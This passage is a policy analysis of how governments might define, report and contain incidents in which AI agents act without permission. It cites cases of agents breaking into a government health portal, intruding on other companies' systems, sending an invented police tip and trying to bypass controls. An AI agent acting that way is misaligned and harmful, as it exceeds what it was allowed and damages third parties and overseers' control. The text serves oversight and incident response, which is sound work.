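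Another problem is that officials would have to know what the invoice's author intended before they could classify the false record. Suppose the invoice came from an honest supplier and contained a clumsy note asking the reader to correct earlier paperwork. The agent makes the same unwanted amendment, but this time the instruction came from neither the operator nor an adversary, so the event may be a control incident.

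The operator usually holds the logs, so it would also be the first to judge the cause. If the evidence is ambiguous, the operator could choose the explanation that suits it without lying. A developer worried about its model's reputation might prefer to blame an attacker, while a company with a legal duty to report cyberattacks might prefer to call the event a malfunction.

### Effect first, cause later

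One remedy is to classify an incident in two stages. The first report would describe the effect, such as access to a private system, a changed record or a payment, and could leave the cause blank. A later report would assign a cause: the operator or principal instructed the agent, an adversary did, nobody did, or investigators could not tell.

This works well for the customs declaration. Officials can see at once that somebody changed a record without the furniture maker's permission and start correcting it. If the logistics firm finds the hidden text, the case goes to investigators who deal with attacks, and if it finds only a misunderstanding, to people who can examine the agent and its controls.

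In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have reported unauthorized access to a government server, rather than a vulnerability, as soon as it found the relevant logs. Hugging Face could have filed a first report about the intrusion into its systems before anyone knew that the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI could have added the cause later.

The RubyGems case is harder to classify by effect because OpenAI and the researchers disagree about both what the agents did and why, so a first report would need to allow for a suspected effect. Anthropic's salary example is harder still. The agent read only permitted documents, worked out salaries from them and changed nothing, so there may be no visible effect unless it tells somebody. Classifying by effect would miss cases in which the only sign of a problem is what the agent worked out.

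The operator may also never report a cause. If it has little to gain from a thorough investigation, it could leave the cause as undetermined, so officials should publish how many cases remain that way. If nearly all of one company's cases remain undetermined, officials would have grounds to ask for its logs. Reporting in two stages means more paperwork, but a country could at least compare its count of effects with an ally's before the investigations are finished.

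### How low should the threshold be?

A threshold based on death or catastrophe produces few reports, and some will come too late to prevent the harm. It also lets companies choose what else to disclose. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only when a newspaper asked for comment.

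A low threshold could produce more reports than officials can review. Anthropic found three cases of unauthorized access in a review of more than 140,000 test runs, according to Hardwareluxx. At that rate, a billion runs would produce about 21,000 cases. These were security tests, so ordinary use should produce far fewer per run. But if every violation of a limit were reportable, the total would also include agents that used a forbidden tool or ignored an instruction about which folder to use. A small national office would struggle to find another case like the Medicare one among so many reports.

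The Frontier Model Forum, a body funded by large AI developers, recommends defining reportable incidents precisely. Its presentation, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separates formal reports to an authority from the ongoing exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. It warns that this exchange should not accidentally trigger a duty to report. The warning is reasonable, even though developers have an interest in keeping that duty narrow. A company will probably share fewer near misses if it fears that mentioning one will lead to a formal inquiry.

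The EU's code of practice already separates recording from reporting. Hennis points out that the AI Act does not mention near misses, but the code requires signatories to consider them when identifying risks and to update their safety documents if near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable. The US practices encourage companies to share near misses with NIST and the NSA.

With voluntary sharing, officials may still see only what companies choose to disclose. At the NIST workshop, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute compared AI with aviation and cybersecurity, and recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure as well as confidential ways to submit reports. The two recommendations suit different events. If an agent enters a foreign agency's server, that agency needs a report that names the agency and the operator. For near misses,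 officials mainly need to see patterns across many companies, and confidentiality would do little to hinder that.

### A minimal common definition

The following definition is a synthesis of these texts and cases. No government has proposed it.

*An agent incident is an event in which an AI agent does something that its principal, its operator or the owner of an affected system did not permit, whatever the cause. It is reportable if the agent gains non-public access to another party's system, takes a listed high-risk action affecting another party, or causes serious harm. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable risk of becoming an agent incident.*

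The high-risk actions could be the same five suggested for the shared list on delegation, which include amending an official record and deleting data. With one list for both purposes, an operator would know beforehand that an action needing special approval also needs a report if the agent takes it without permission.

The definition refers to the owner of the affected system because the operator's limits are unreliable. An operator might set very loose limits or order the agent to break in. The October definition excludes break-ins that the operator ordered, even though the server's owner suffers the same intrusion. Criminal operators will not report themselves, so victims would have to report these break-ins.

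The October practices advise companies to score incidents by severity, and the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. Four levels would probably be enough at first.

| Level | What happened | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Near miss | The agent stayed within its limits or a control stopped it, but there was a foreseeable risk | A filter blocks an agent's request to a forbidden website | Record, and share in bulk |
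| 1: Crossed limit | The agent exceeded its permission without a reportable effect on anyone else | The failed attempts to bypass controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Record, and share in bulk |
| 2: Outside effect | The agent gained non-public access to another party's system or took a listed action affecting another party | The Medicare portal and the amended customs declaration | Report |
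| 3: Serious | The event caused serious harm, or an intrusion is still under way | Hugging Face during the attack | Report urgently |

The failed attempts in Australia belong at level 1 because government websites face failed attacks all the time, and one more report would rarely help. A country that disagreed could ask for reports of level 1 incidents involving its most sensitive systems without changing the definition.

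The gym-booking assistant that removed a stranger from a waiting list is a borderline case. On a literal reading, the assistant deleted another party's data, so the incident belongs at level 2, but few national cyber agencies would want a report of it. An exemption could cover minor events at private organisations if the affected organisation already knows about the event, can repair the damage itself and finds no break-in. The exemption would not apply to the customs declaration, because customs is a public body and the false record might change how much tax the furniture maker owes.

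## Who should be told, how soon and with what information?

The amended customs declaration is a level 2 incident on the scale above, so someone should report it, but the laws now in force or about to take effect probably wouldn't require anyone to. Those laws mostly apply to the companies that train the largest AI models, not to a logistics firm that uses one. They also require reports to go to regulators chosen with the developer in mind, so customs officials in country C might not learn of the incident even if a developer reported it on time.

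### The existing duties

| Rule | Recipient | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | The Act's confidentiality rules apply |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Same | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Learning that the model was involved | Same |
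| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Exempt from the public records law |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred | Exempt from public records |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Reasonably believing that an incident occurred | Exempt from the freedom of information law |
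| US practices 8 to 10 (voluntary) | Affected parties, then government, then the public | Public details "as early as feasible" | — | — |

The EU's deadlines in days come from its code of practice. In the version published in July 2025, developers that sign the code promise a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The EU's Act itself gives no number of days, and Fischer and Presta quote only the general phrase in the table.

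California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Its reporting section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York's original bill was broader, but amendments signed on 27 March brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's deadline is still shorter and starts earlier. Developers have 72 hours from when they know enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, says New York's new office may also require follow-up reports, and that reports to it are confidential.

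The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses almost the same wording and lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report. All three states cut the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer then notifies whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police.

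The start date of the Illinois duty is less clear. Fischer and Presta give the start of 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to give 1 January 2028. The Act sets the 2028 date for developers' safety frameworks and audits, and its section on incident reports has no start date of its own. The earlier date therefore seems more likely, but a developer would want the state to confirm it.

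The event that starts a reporting deadline may matter more than the deadline's length. A developer that must report within 15 days of "discovering" an incident could argue that it has discovered nothing until it finishes checking. That argument is harder to make if the deadline runs from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 uses this reasonable-belief test for cyberattacks on services such as power and water, with a 72-hour deadline. CISA had aimed to issue the final rule in September 2026. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* explains that the 72 hours can start before a forensic investigation is finished, although the organisation needs some facts behind its belief.

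Of the routes in the table, only the voluntary US practices of October 2026 start with notifying victims. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, practice 8 asks companies to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to its target, and to give the victims' response teams timelines and transcripts. Practice 9 asks companies to meet any legal duty to report to CISA or the police, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to the AI centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it broke into. Under practice 10, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should share details with the public, where appropriate,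 "as early as feasible", which leaves the timing to them.

### The Medicare breach under each clock

None of these rules clearly applied to the Medicare breach. Suppose that one had, and that OpenAI's discovery on 11 August started the clock.

| Clock | First notice due | Days after the break-in | Days earlier than the actual notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 August | 55 | 29 |
| 72 hours | 14 August | 57 | 27 |
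| 5 days | 16 August | 59 | 25 |
| 15 days | 26 August | 69 | 15 |
| What happened | 10 September | 84 | — |

Services Australia took four days to confirm the vulnerability after staff found OpenAI's email. If a 72-hour deadline had applied and somebody had read the email when it arrived, the agency might have confirmed the vulnerability by about 18 August.

The date of discovery is more ambiguous than it looks in the table. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company's review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. If software flagged a run on Monday and an engineer read the log a week later, a developer could call either day the discovery. The day the engineer read it is the fairer choice, because automatic flags will often be wrong.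 But the rule then also needs a limit on how long a serious flag can go unread, or a developer could postpone its deadlines by leaving flags unread.

These deadlines run from discovery, so none of them covers the 54 days before 11 August. TechRadar reports that the invented tip Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, so a 72-hour deadline would have started only after that.

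A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can reward a developer for not looking, because a company that never searches its old logs has nothing to report. Governments could separately require developers to review the logs of risky tests within a set period, perhaps 30 days. They could also require every report to give the dates of the event and its discovery, and publish each developer's typical gap between the two. This would expose a company that regularly takes two months to notice what its agents have done, even if it meets every reporting deadline.

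### Telling the regulator and telling the victim

If California's law had covered the breach, OpenAI would have reported it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments or the organisation whose system the agent entered. Australia would have found out this way only if state officials had chosen to tell the federal government and federal officials had then chosen to tell the Australian government.

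The form might not have helped them. California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for New York, and Illinois uses them too. None of the three states has a field for the affected organisation or its country, so a developer could probably comply by writing only that a model had gained access to a government website. The states will publish annual summaries, starting with California from January 2027, but these will be anonymised and aggregated, so an affected country could not reliably find its own case.

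A report to the EU's AI Office has a similar limit, since Article 55 does not require anyone to tell a victim outside the EU. Article 73 of the same Act, which covers high-risk systems such as recruitment software, is a better model because it directs the report to the authorities of the EU country where the incident occurred. Allied governments could adopt that rule among themselves. The forum post *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that current differences in reporting and escalation leave gaps between jurisdictions, and that a warning must come early enough for other countries to act on it.

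Under a workable allied rule, the agent's operator would send the same first alert to the affected organisation, to a national contact in that organisation's country and to the operator's own regulator. The affected organisation can fix the vulnerability. The national contact, on whichever network governments choose, makes sure that somebody senior has read the alert, which did not happen with the tips inbox. The regulator can ask the operator for more information. If the operator cannot tell which country a server belongs to, its regulator could forward the alert.

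That duty would have to apply to operators as well as developers. The Illinois law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and such a developer may have no logs of what the logistics firm's agent did at customs. Until a law covers operators, contracts could impose part of the duty. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. Customs could require such a term before accepting filings from AI agents, though it would be harder to impose on agents acting without permission.

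Victims also need a way to report incidents. TechRadar's columnist counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He objects that the October practices are written for the companies and not for those parties. But in one of the practices, NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to create inbound channels where affected third parties can report an incident. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July only if it had known whom to contact, so a national contact should also accept reports about an agent whose operator is unknown. Illinois will require large developers to name three contacts for government enquiries but will omit their details from the list it publishes, so allied agencies would need access to the full list.

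### A report in three stages

Companies mostly don't have to choose between a fast report and an accurate one if they can file more than once. Signatories to the EU's code already report in stages. After the first report, they update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California and Illinois allow developers to amend a report but do not require them to.

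Two existing formats could supply most of the contents. One is the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), published in April 2025 by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies. FIRE gives banks and other financial firms one set of definitions for reporting operational failures, including cyberattacks, to different authorities. It has 99 items, 51 of them optional. It separates initial, intermediate and final reports, so a bank can send a few facts on the first day and fill in the rest of the same form later. Authorities can leave out optional items without changing what the others mean, and the reports are machine-readable.

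The OECD's common reporting framework, from February 2025, has 29 criteria, only some of them mandatory. It covers the AI system, its task, the people harmed and the kind of harm better than FIRE does. But it is mainly meant to let governments compare incidents and learn from them, so it is less suited to the first hours of an emergency. FIRE is less suited to agents because it is mostly designed for firms reporting incidents that they suffered themselves, whereas an agent's operator will often be reporting damage to somebody else. An allied form could take its stages from FIRE and its description of the AI system from the OECD, and add fields for the other party affected.

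The next table sketches such a form, filled in for the Medicare case. The last column marks the minimum information two countries would need to recognise that their reports describe the same event.

| Field | Stage | Medicare example | Needed to match two reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected organisation, system and country | First alert | Services Australia, Medicare statistics portal, Australia | **Yes** |
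| Time of the first known activity, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) | First alert | 18 June, about 18:00 to 19:00 | **Yes** |
| Known or suspected effect | First alert | Access to non-public files | **Yes** |
| Who is reporting, with a reference number and a contact on duty | First alert | OpenAI and a named engineer | No, but it links later reports |
| Whether the activity has stopped | First alert | Yes | No |
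| Date and manner of discovery | First alert | 11 August, in a search of old logs | No |
| Operator, agent and model version | Update, or earlier if known | OpenAI, an experimental model | No, because the victim may not know |
| Data and credentials reached | Update | Program files and settings, with credentials still under review | No |
| Cause | Final account | Instructed, adversarial, uninstructed or undetermined | No |
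| Repairs and remaining risk | Final account | Flaw closed and exposed credentials replaced | No |

The reported time needs a common standard because the Medicare break-in happened when it was 19 June in Canberra and 18 June in San Francisco, so two officials comparing dates could have mistaken one event for two. The minimum information doesn't include the operator's name because a victim such as Hugging Face may not know it. An official could still have matched Hugging Face's report to a later one from OpenAI, because both would have named the same systems and dates. Matching would be less certain for a huge cloud service that suffers many intrusions a day, so investigators would need technical traces such as network addresses, which the update could supply.

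The update should be compulsory because first answers can change, as OpenAI's did when it reversed its initial account of the credentials. A form with "still under review" as an option in the credentials field might have led Services Australia to replace its credentials at once.

A deadline of 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred seems about right for level 2, and 24 hours for level 3, where an intrusion may still be under way. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would require 24 hours in every case, and it defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the safety argument a developer gives the government before release. With a definition that broad, a 24-hour limit could produce many hurried reports about events with no victim. An update after a week and a final account within 60 days of resolution would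 suit both levels. Governments would be guessing at first, and should revise the numbers once they have a year of reports.

### What Australia, Singapore and the companies want

Australia has not yet set a reporting deadline. Its government backed all 18 recommendations of the review that followed the breach, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident*, but it has committed only to consider making reporting mandatory. Some Australian law may already apply. Privacy commissioner Carly Kind, referring in particular to cybersecurity rules, said that AI companies calling for new regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already", as quoted by White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

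On 13 October, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share incident details immediately, so that governments could understand events in real time. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with Singapore that includes technical exchanges on incident response.

Lehane responded for OpenAI two days after Shanmugam's remarks, promising that the company would contact affected agencies and organisations immediately once it was "confident" that it had identified an incident. He gave no deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. He supported common reporting norms, through legislation or regulation and eventually international standards, with governments choosing their own deadlines.

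OpenAI and Singapore both say "immediately", but OpenAI's promise applies only once the company feels sure. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its 30-day delay in telling Australia. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI, in its apology to Australia, admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon told the Australian committee that the company had since made reporting immediate, and that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for their technical counterparts when they should have gone to government officials. A reasonable-belief deadline would require little change from OpenAI if it now intends to send preliminary findings, but if it intends to finish checking first, Singapore would not be getting what it asked for.

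Lehane pointed out that some governments want a deep analysis before anyone contacts them, while others want to hear "as soon as we know". A staged report meets both needs, as long as the first group agrees to receive an alert that it can ignore until the update.

TeckNexus' *A Coalition of 120 Organisations Wants a Standard Way to Report AI* describes an industry plan, reported by Axios in August, for a standard way to document and share security and operational incidents involving agents. The coalition behind it has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. TeckNexus explains that reporting frameworks in aviation and cybersecurity usually contain incident categories, a format for causes and effects, and a way to share the results, but it does not quote the coalition's own fields or any deadline. Its account is therefore evidence of commercial interest in a common format,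 but does not show what the format would contain. TeckNexus also cautions that the proposal is not an adopted standard and that buyers cannot yet cite it in contracts.

### Objections to early reporting

Companies worry about alerting people too soon. The National Law Review's *Cyber Incident Response*, which draws on thousands of data breaches, warns that notifying a customer with few facts and no clear timeline can be counterproductive. An agency may take a working service offline over an event that turns out to be harmless. Staging the report reduces this risk because the first alert goes to security staff, not the public, states what is unconfirmed and gives the date of the next update. A company should also be able to withdraw an alert without penalty. Even so, a small agency that received several false alarms a week would soon stop treating them as urgent. Officials should count the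 withdrawn alerts and, if there are too many, raise the threshold for sending them.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A company's first written account of an incident may later become evidence against it, so lawyers will want to review every word. The October practices do not mention legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. The National Law Review suggests running investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. Governments could agree that a report is not an admission of fault, as the EU's code already provides. They could also agree not to use the act of reporting against the company, while leaving it liable for what its agent did.

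But confidentiality protections in one country do not automatically apply in another. California's exemption from its public records law does not bind Australia's parliament, where a minister has already tabled the correspondence about the Medicare breach. SC Media's *One report, many missions* argues that, within the US government, the protections on a cyber report should travel with it from agency to agency. Allies would need to promise each other the same, while still allowing parliaments to investigate their own governments. Companies would probably not get complete secrecy, and victims would have good reason to oppose it.

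An alert may also reveal the weakness it describes. If OpenAI had emailed a dozen officials the method its agent used on the Medicare portal, an attacker with access to any one of their inboxes could have used it too. The officials didn't need to know the method to act. The first alert can name the affected system and describe the effect, while the technical details go only to the people who will repair the system, over an encrypted channel. Companies already handle software vulnerabilities this way, and publication can wait until the repair is finished.

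The last complaint is that companies must file too many reports. Besides its 72-hour duty, CIRCIA will require critical infrastructure companies in the United States to report ransom payments within 24 hours. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* adds that cleared defence contractors must also report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours, and that listed companies have four days to make disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission. If an agent entered systems in six countries, the company could have to file six more reports. SC Media proposes that a company file one complete report with CISA, which would pass it to the other agencies. California and Illinois allow a limited version of this, since each can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that it judges at least as strict as its own. Neither state's law does the same for foreign rules, so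 a full report to the Australian government would not satisfy California's requirement. With a common form, the company could write one report for all six countries, but until the laws change it would still have to send it to each of them and meet the shortest deadline.

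## What should a common containment standard require?

Reporting an incident promptly does not stop the agent. If the logistics firm's agent keeps amending declarations, officials in country C need someone to halt it, and later they need a good reason to let it back in. A common standard would therefore have to cover keeping an agent within its permitted environment, stopping it when it leaves, and showing that the boundary holds before work resumes. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, finds that researchers have written almost exclusively about preventing a loss of control rather than responding to one.

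### The US practices of October 2026

The most detailed official text on all three duties is the *Key Practices* that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls it the US government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test models. Its ten voluntary practices cover five stages of incident handling: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The first seven practices cover containment.

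The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA said it was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. The practices "may also apply" to businesses that deploy such agents, like the logistics firm. An allied standard would have to cover these operators from the start.

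Practices 1 and 2 cover preparation. An operator should give the agent only the access its task requires, discard each machine after one job where possible, and send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, preferably one that allows only listed destinations. The operator should also tell the agent its limits, but the agencies advise designing the controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. Senior leaders should approve the risk before a run starts, although one risk assessment can cover several runs.

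Under practices 3 and 4, which cover detection, the operator should monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. Agents should have no access to the monitors or the logs, and both people and AI systems should test whether the monitors work. Developers may find the human involvement difficult. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in tests because there is so much data.

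Practices 5 and 6 cover the response. An operator's shutdown policy should apply when an agent misbehaves, a control fails or somebody tampers with a monitor. The operator would then halt an agent it could no longer watch, even if it had seen nothing wrong. It should revoke any credentials the agent reached and rebuild the affected machines, copying them first so that rebuilding doesn't destroy evidence. It should also keep the evidence, including the agent's blocked attempts, and have people verify the main facts, with a cross-check by models from a different family, as the National Law Review summarises.

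Under practice 7, the operator rebuilds from known good copies and, before restarting, confirms that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. It also checks that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did, and records who accepted the remaining risk. Replaying the recorded actions is a better test than running the agent again. AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, as ExecutiveGov's account of NIST's May workshop notes, so a second run without incident proves little. A successful replay still shows only that the controls catch that one sequence of actions.

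### What the UK institute changed after July

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to contain its own agents before the US text existed. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff found that agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organisations. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

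The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI took up to three days to notice it and then an hour to stop it. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran, and eventually detected the activity through general security monitoring.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they used it for things nobody had anticipated, without breaking out of their sandbox. Under a standard that required only that agents stay inside the sandbox, these runs would have counted as contained. A common standard must also specify what an agent may do through any connection out of the sandbox.

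AISI has announced three changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, which used to be granted by default, and engineers are building finer network controls for the cybersecurity tests. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens. Finally, test designers should assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and should limit the possible damage beforehand. They will also check that the task has a legitimate solution, because faulty instructions had made tasks appear unsolvable to some agents.

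This is AISI's own account, and when it was published AISI was still discussing the scope of an independent review with METR. AISI's 1 October update covered both the security changes it had made and "the work that remains". The one-hour halt is still a useful benchmark. AISI ran the agents, controlled the machines and had the authority to stop everything, so a halt would probably take longer if those roles were divided among three countries.

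### Outcomes a second country could check

Most official texts describe what an operator should do but not how well it must do it. The US practices call for mechanisms to "rapidly" stop an agent but set no time limit. Similarly, an older NIST control requires fail-safe steps when certain failures occur but leaves each organisation to write its own list of failures and steps, according to Cloudaware's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures*. Two operators could both comply even if one stopped its agents in a second and the other took until the next morning.

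The table turns the three duties into results that officials from another country could test.

| Outcome | Agreed measure today | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Time from forbidden action to alert | None found | Stage a harmless violation in a drill and time the alert |
| Time from alert to halt | None found | In the same drill, record the last action by any copy or sub-agent |
| Time to withdraw all credentials | None found, though technical formats for the signals exist | Try every credential after the halt |
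| Log retention | Partial, in EU law | Request the full record of a past run, chosen at random |
| Independent testing | None found on who qualifies or what they must test | Repeat a sample of the tester's checks |
| Readiness to restart | A voluntary US checklist without pass marks | Replay a recorded incident against the new controls |

The standard should time the alert and the halt separately, or an operator could report AISI's one hour and leave out the three days. The halt should also be automatic when the operator's own monitor raises the alarm. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

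Operators and inspectors would also have to agree on what counts as stopping an agent. Workshop participants said that isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can have access to many tools and connected services. As with revocation, the measured time should run until the halt has taken effect everywhere, for every copy and sub-agent.

The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs of high-risk systems, though that duty does not yet apply. NIST is only considering whether to update its guidance on managing logs. Six months looks like a reasonable minimum for agents, since the delays in the known cases of 2026 ran to about four months at most. That evidence is biased, because nobody can discover an old incident in deleted logs. After an incident is reported, the operator should keep the relevant logs until the investigation ends. Operators whose customers insist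 that no data be kept would need an exception, perhaps a sealed record that only the customer can open.

Independent testing poses another problem because few organisations do it. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. Governments can also lose access to models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing some of the newest models before AISI resumed its tests in October. An allied standard could let a foreign tester examine the controls with an older model or a scripted program instead. The tester could then measure how long a halt takes, but not find out whether the newest model could defeat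 the controls.

There is an allied precedent for testing containment instead of accepting an operator's assurance. CISA and its Five Eyes partners are assessing whether organisations can isolate and recover their systems, and plan to turn the results into practical guidance, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. The work concerns critical infrastructure, but CISA's Matthew Rogers gave a reason for testing that also applies to AI agents: "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work."

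### Asking another country to stop an agent

The US containment practices largely assume that one operator can detect the problem, decide what to do and carry it out. In the customs example, those tasks fall to three different countries.

Country C can shut the agent out of its own systems, but it has to request a halt to stop the agent elsewhere. Any organisation whose system an agent has entered or changed should be able to request a halt through its national contact, which would confirm that the request is genuine before signing it. Without this check, the furniture maker's competitor could pose as a customs official and have the firm's agent switched off.

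If the victim does not know who runs the agent, the national contact can start with the company that owns the server. That company knows its customer and can forward the request without revealing the customer's name. Hugging Face might have been able to use this route in July.

Country B can compel the logistics firm and country A can compel the server company, but country C can only make requests of either. Each country would need a contact on duty at all hours and an official with the legal power to order a halt. The two may work in different bodies. AISI, for example, does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports, so it could advise on a halt, but an order would have to come from another body.

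Operators need the same clarity. The FedScoop opinion piece *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which an analyst detects stolen credentials but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. In the same exercise, the warning to the government lacks the technical evidence officials need to act.

Britain may settle some of this. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the digital department, the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI would develop ways to respond to and contain agent incidents. He also announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covering loss of control. Richard Wainwright of the identity company Okta wants kill switches to be considered for the bill, saying that everyone wants a "big red button" for rogue agents, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A kill switch is of little use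 unless its operator knows which agent to stop and has the authority to stop it.

The evidence required to halt an agent should depend on how much harm a mistaken halt could do. No government appears to have agreed on a scale, so the one below is a sketch. Its time limits are guesses to test in exercises.

| Action | Who decides | Evidence needed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the agent at one service | The affected service | Its own logs | As long as it chooses |
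| Pause the agent's work in the requesting country | The operator, on a signed request | The time, system and effect, and a credential or address that leads to the operator | One hour, renewable once the country shares logs |
| Suspend every copy of the agent | The operator or, if it refuses, its own government | Logs, and a reason to think the fault affects other copies | Until the operator passes the restart checks |
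| Isolate the machine | The server company, under an order from its own government | The same logs, and evidence that the operator cannot or will not act | Until the order expires |

An operator that declined to pause an agent would have to explain why within the hour. If nobody could reach the operator during an intrusion, country A could let the server company isolate the machine first and seek the order afterwards. The company should copy the machine's contents before switching it off. Under the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, one country can already ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days. But that power is for criminal cases, and an agent acting without instructions may not have committed a crime.

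### Stopping only the right agent

A broad halt could do more damage than the false declaration. The server in country A may also run software for unrelated companies, and the logistics firm's forty copies may be working for dozens of clients. In slides for NIST's workshop, Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing a decision tree before an incident. The tree covers what an organisation can isolate "without breaking production" and the consequences of doing nothing.

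For the customs agent, the tree would start with the smallest useful step, withdrawing the credential of the one copy that filed the amendment. If other copies did the same, the firm would suspend all of them. Isolating the server would come last. Most customs forms can wait an hour, but abruptly stopping an agent that orders medicines for a hospital may be dangerous. Operators should tell their national contact in advance about any work that may be dangerous to interrupt and name the person or system that would take over.

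The standard should also guard against governments misusing halt requests. A country that disliked a lawful foreign service could call its agents a threat and demand a worldwide halt. A request should therefore cover only what an agent does to systems in the requesting country, and the operator or the operator's government should decide on any wider suspension. Each request should go into a record that all the countries can inspect, so that a government that often requests mistaken halts would soon have to provide more evidence.

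Some agents may be impossible to contain on request. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Gruetzemacher distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible, and argues that the latter call for immediate investment in resilience. In such cases, Country C would have to disconnect its essential systems to protect them, and CISA and its partners are assessing the ability to do this.

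### Victims, small evaluators and realistic tests

A TechRadar columnist's criticism that the October practices are a script for the companies also applies to containment. An operator could follow practices 5 to 7 perfectly, halting its agent and restarting it safely, while the victim was still looking for whatever the agent had left behind. SANS, a security training organisation, asks businesses whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers, but many small organisations probably couldn't answer.

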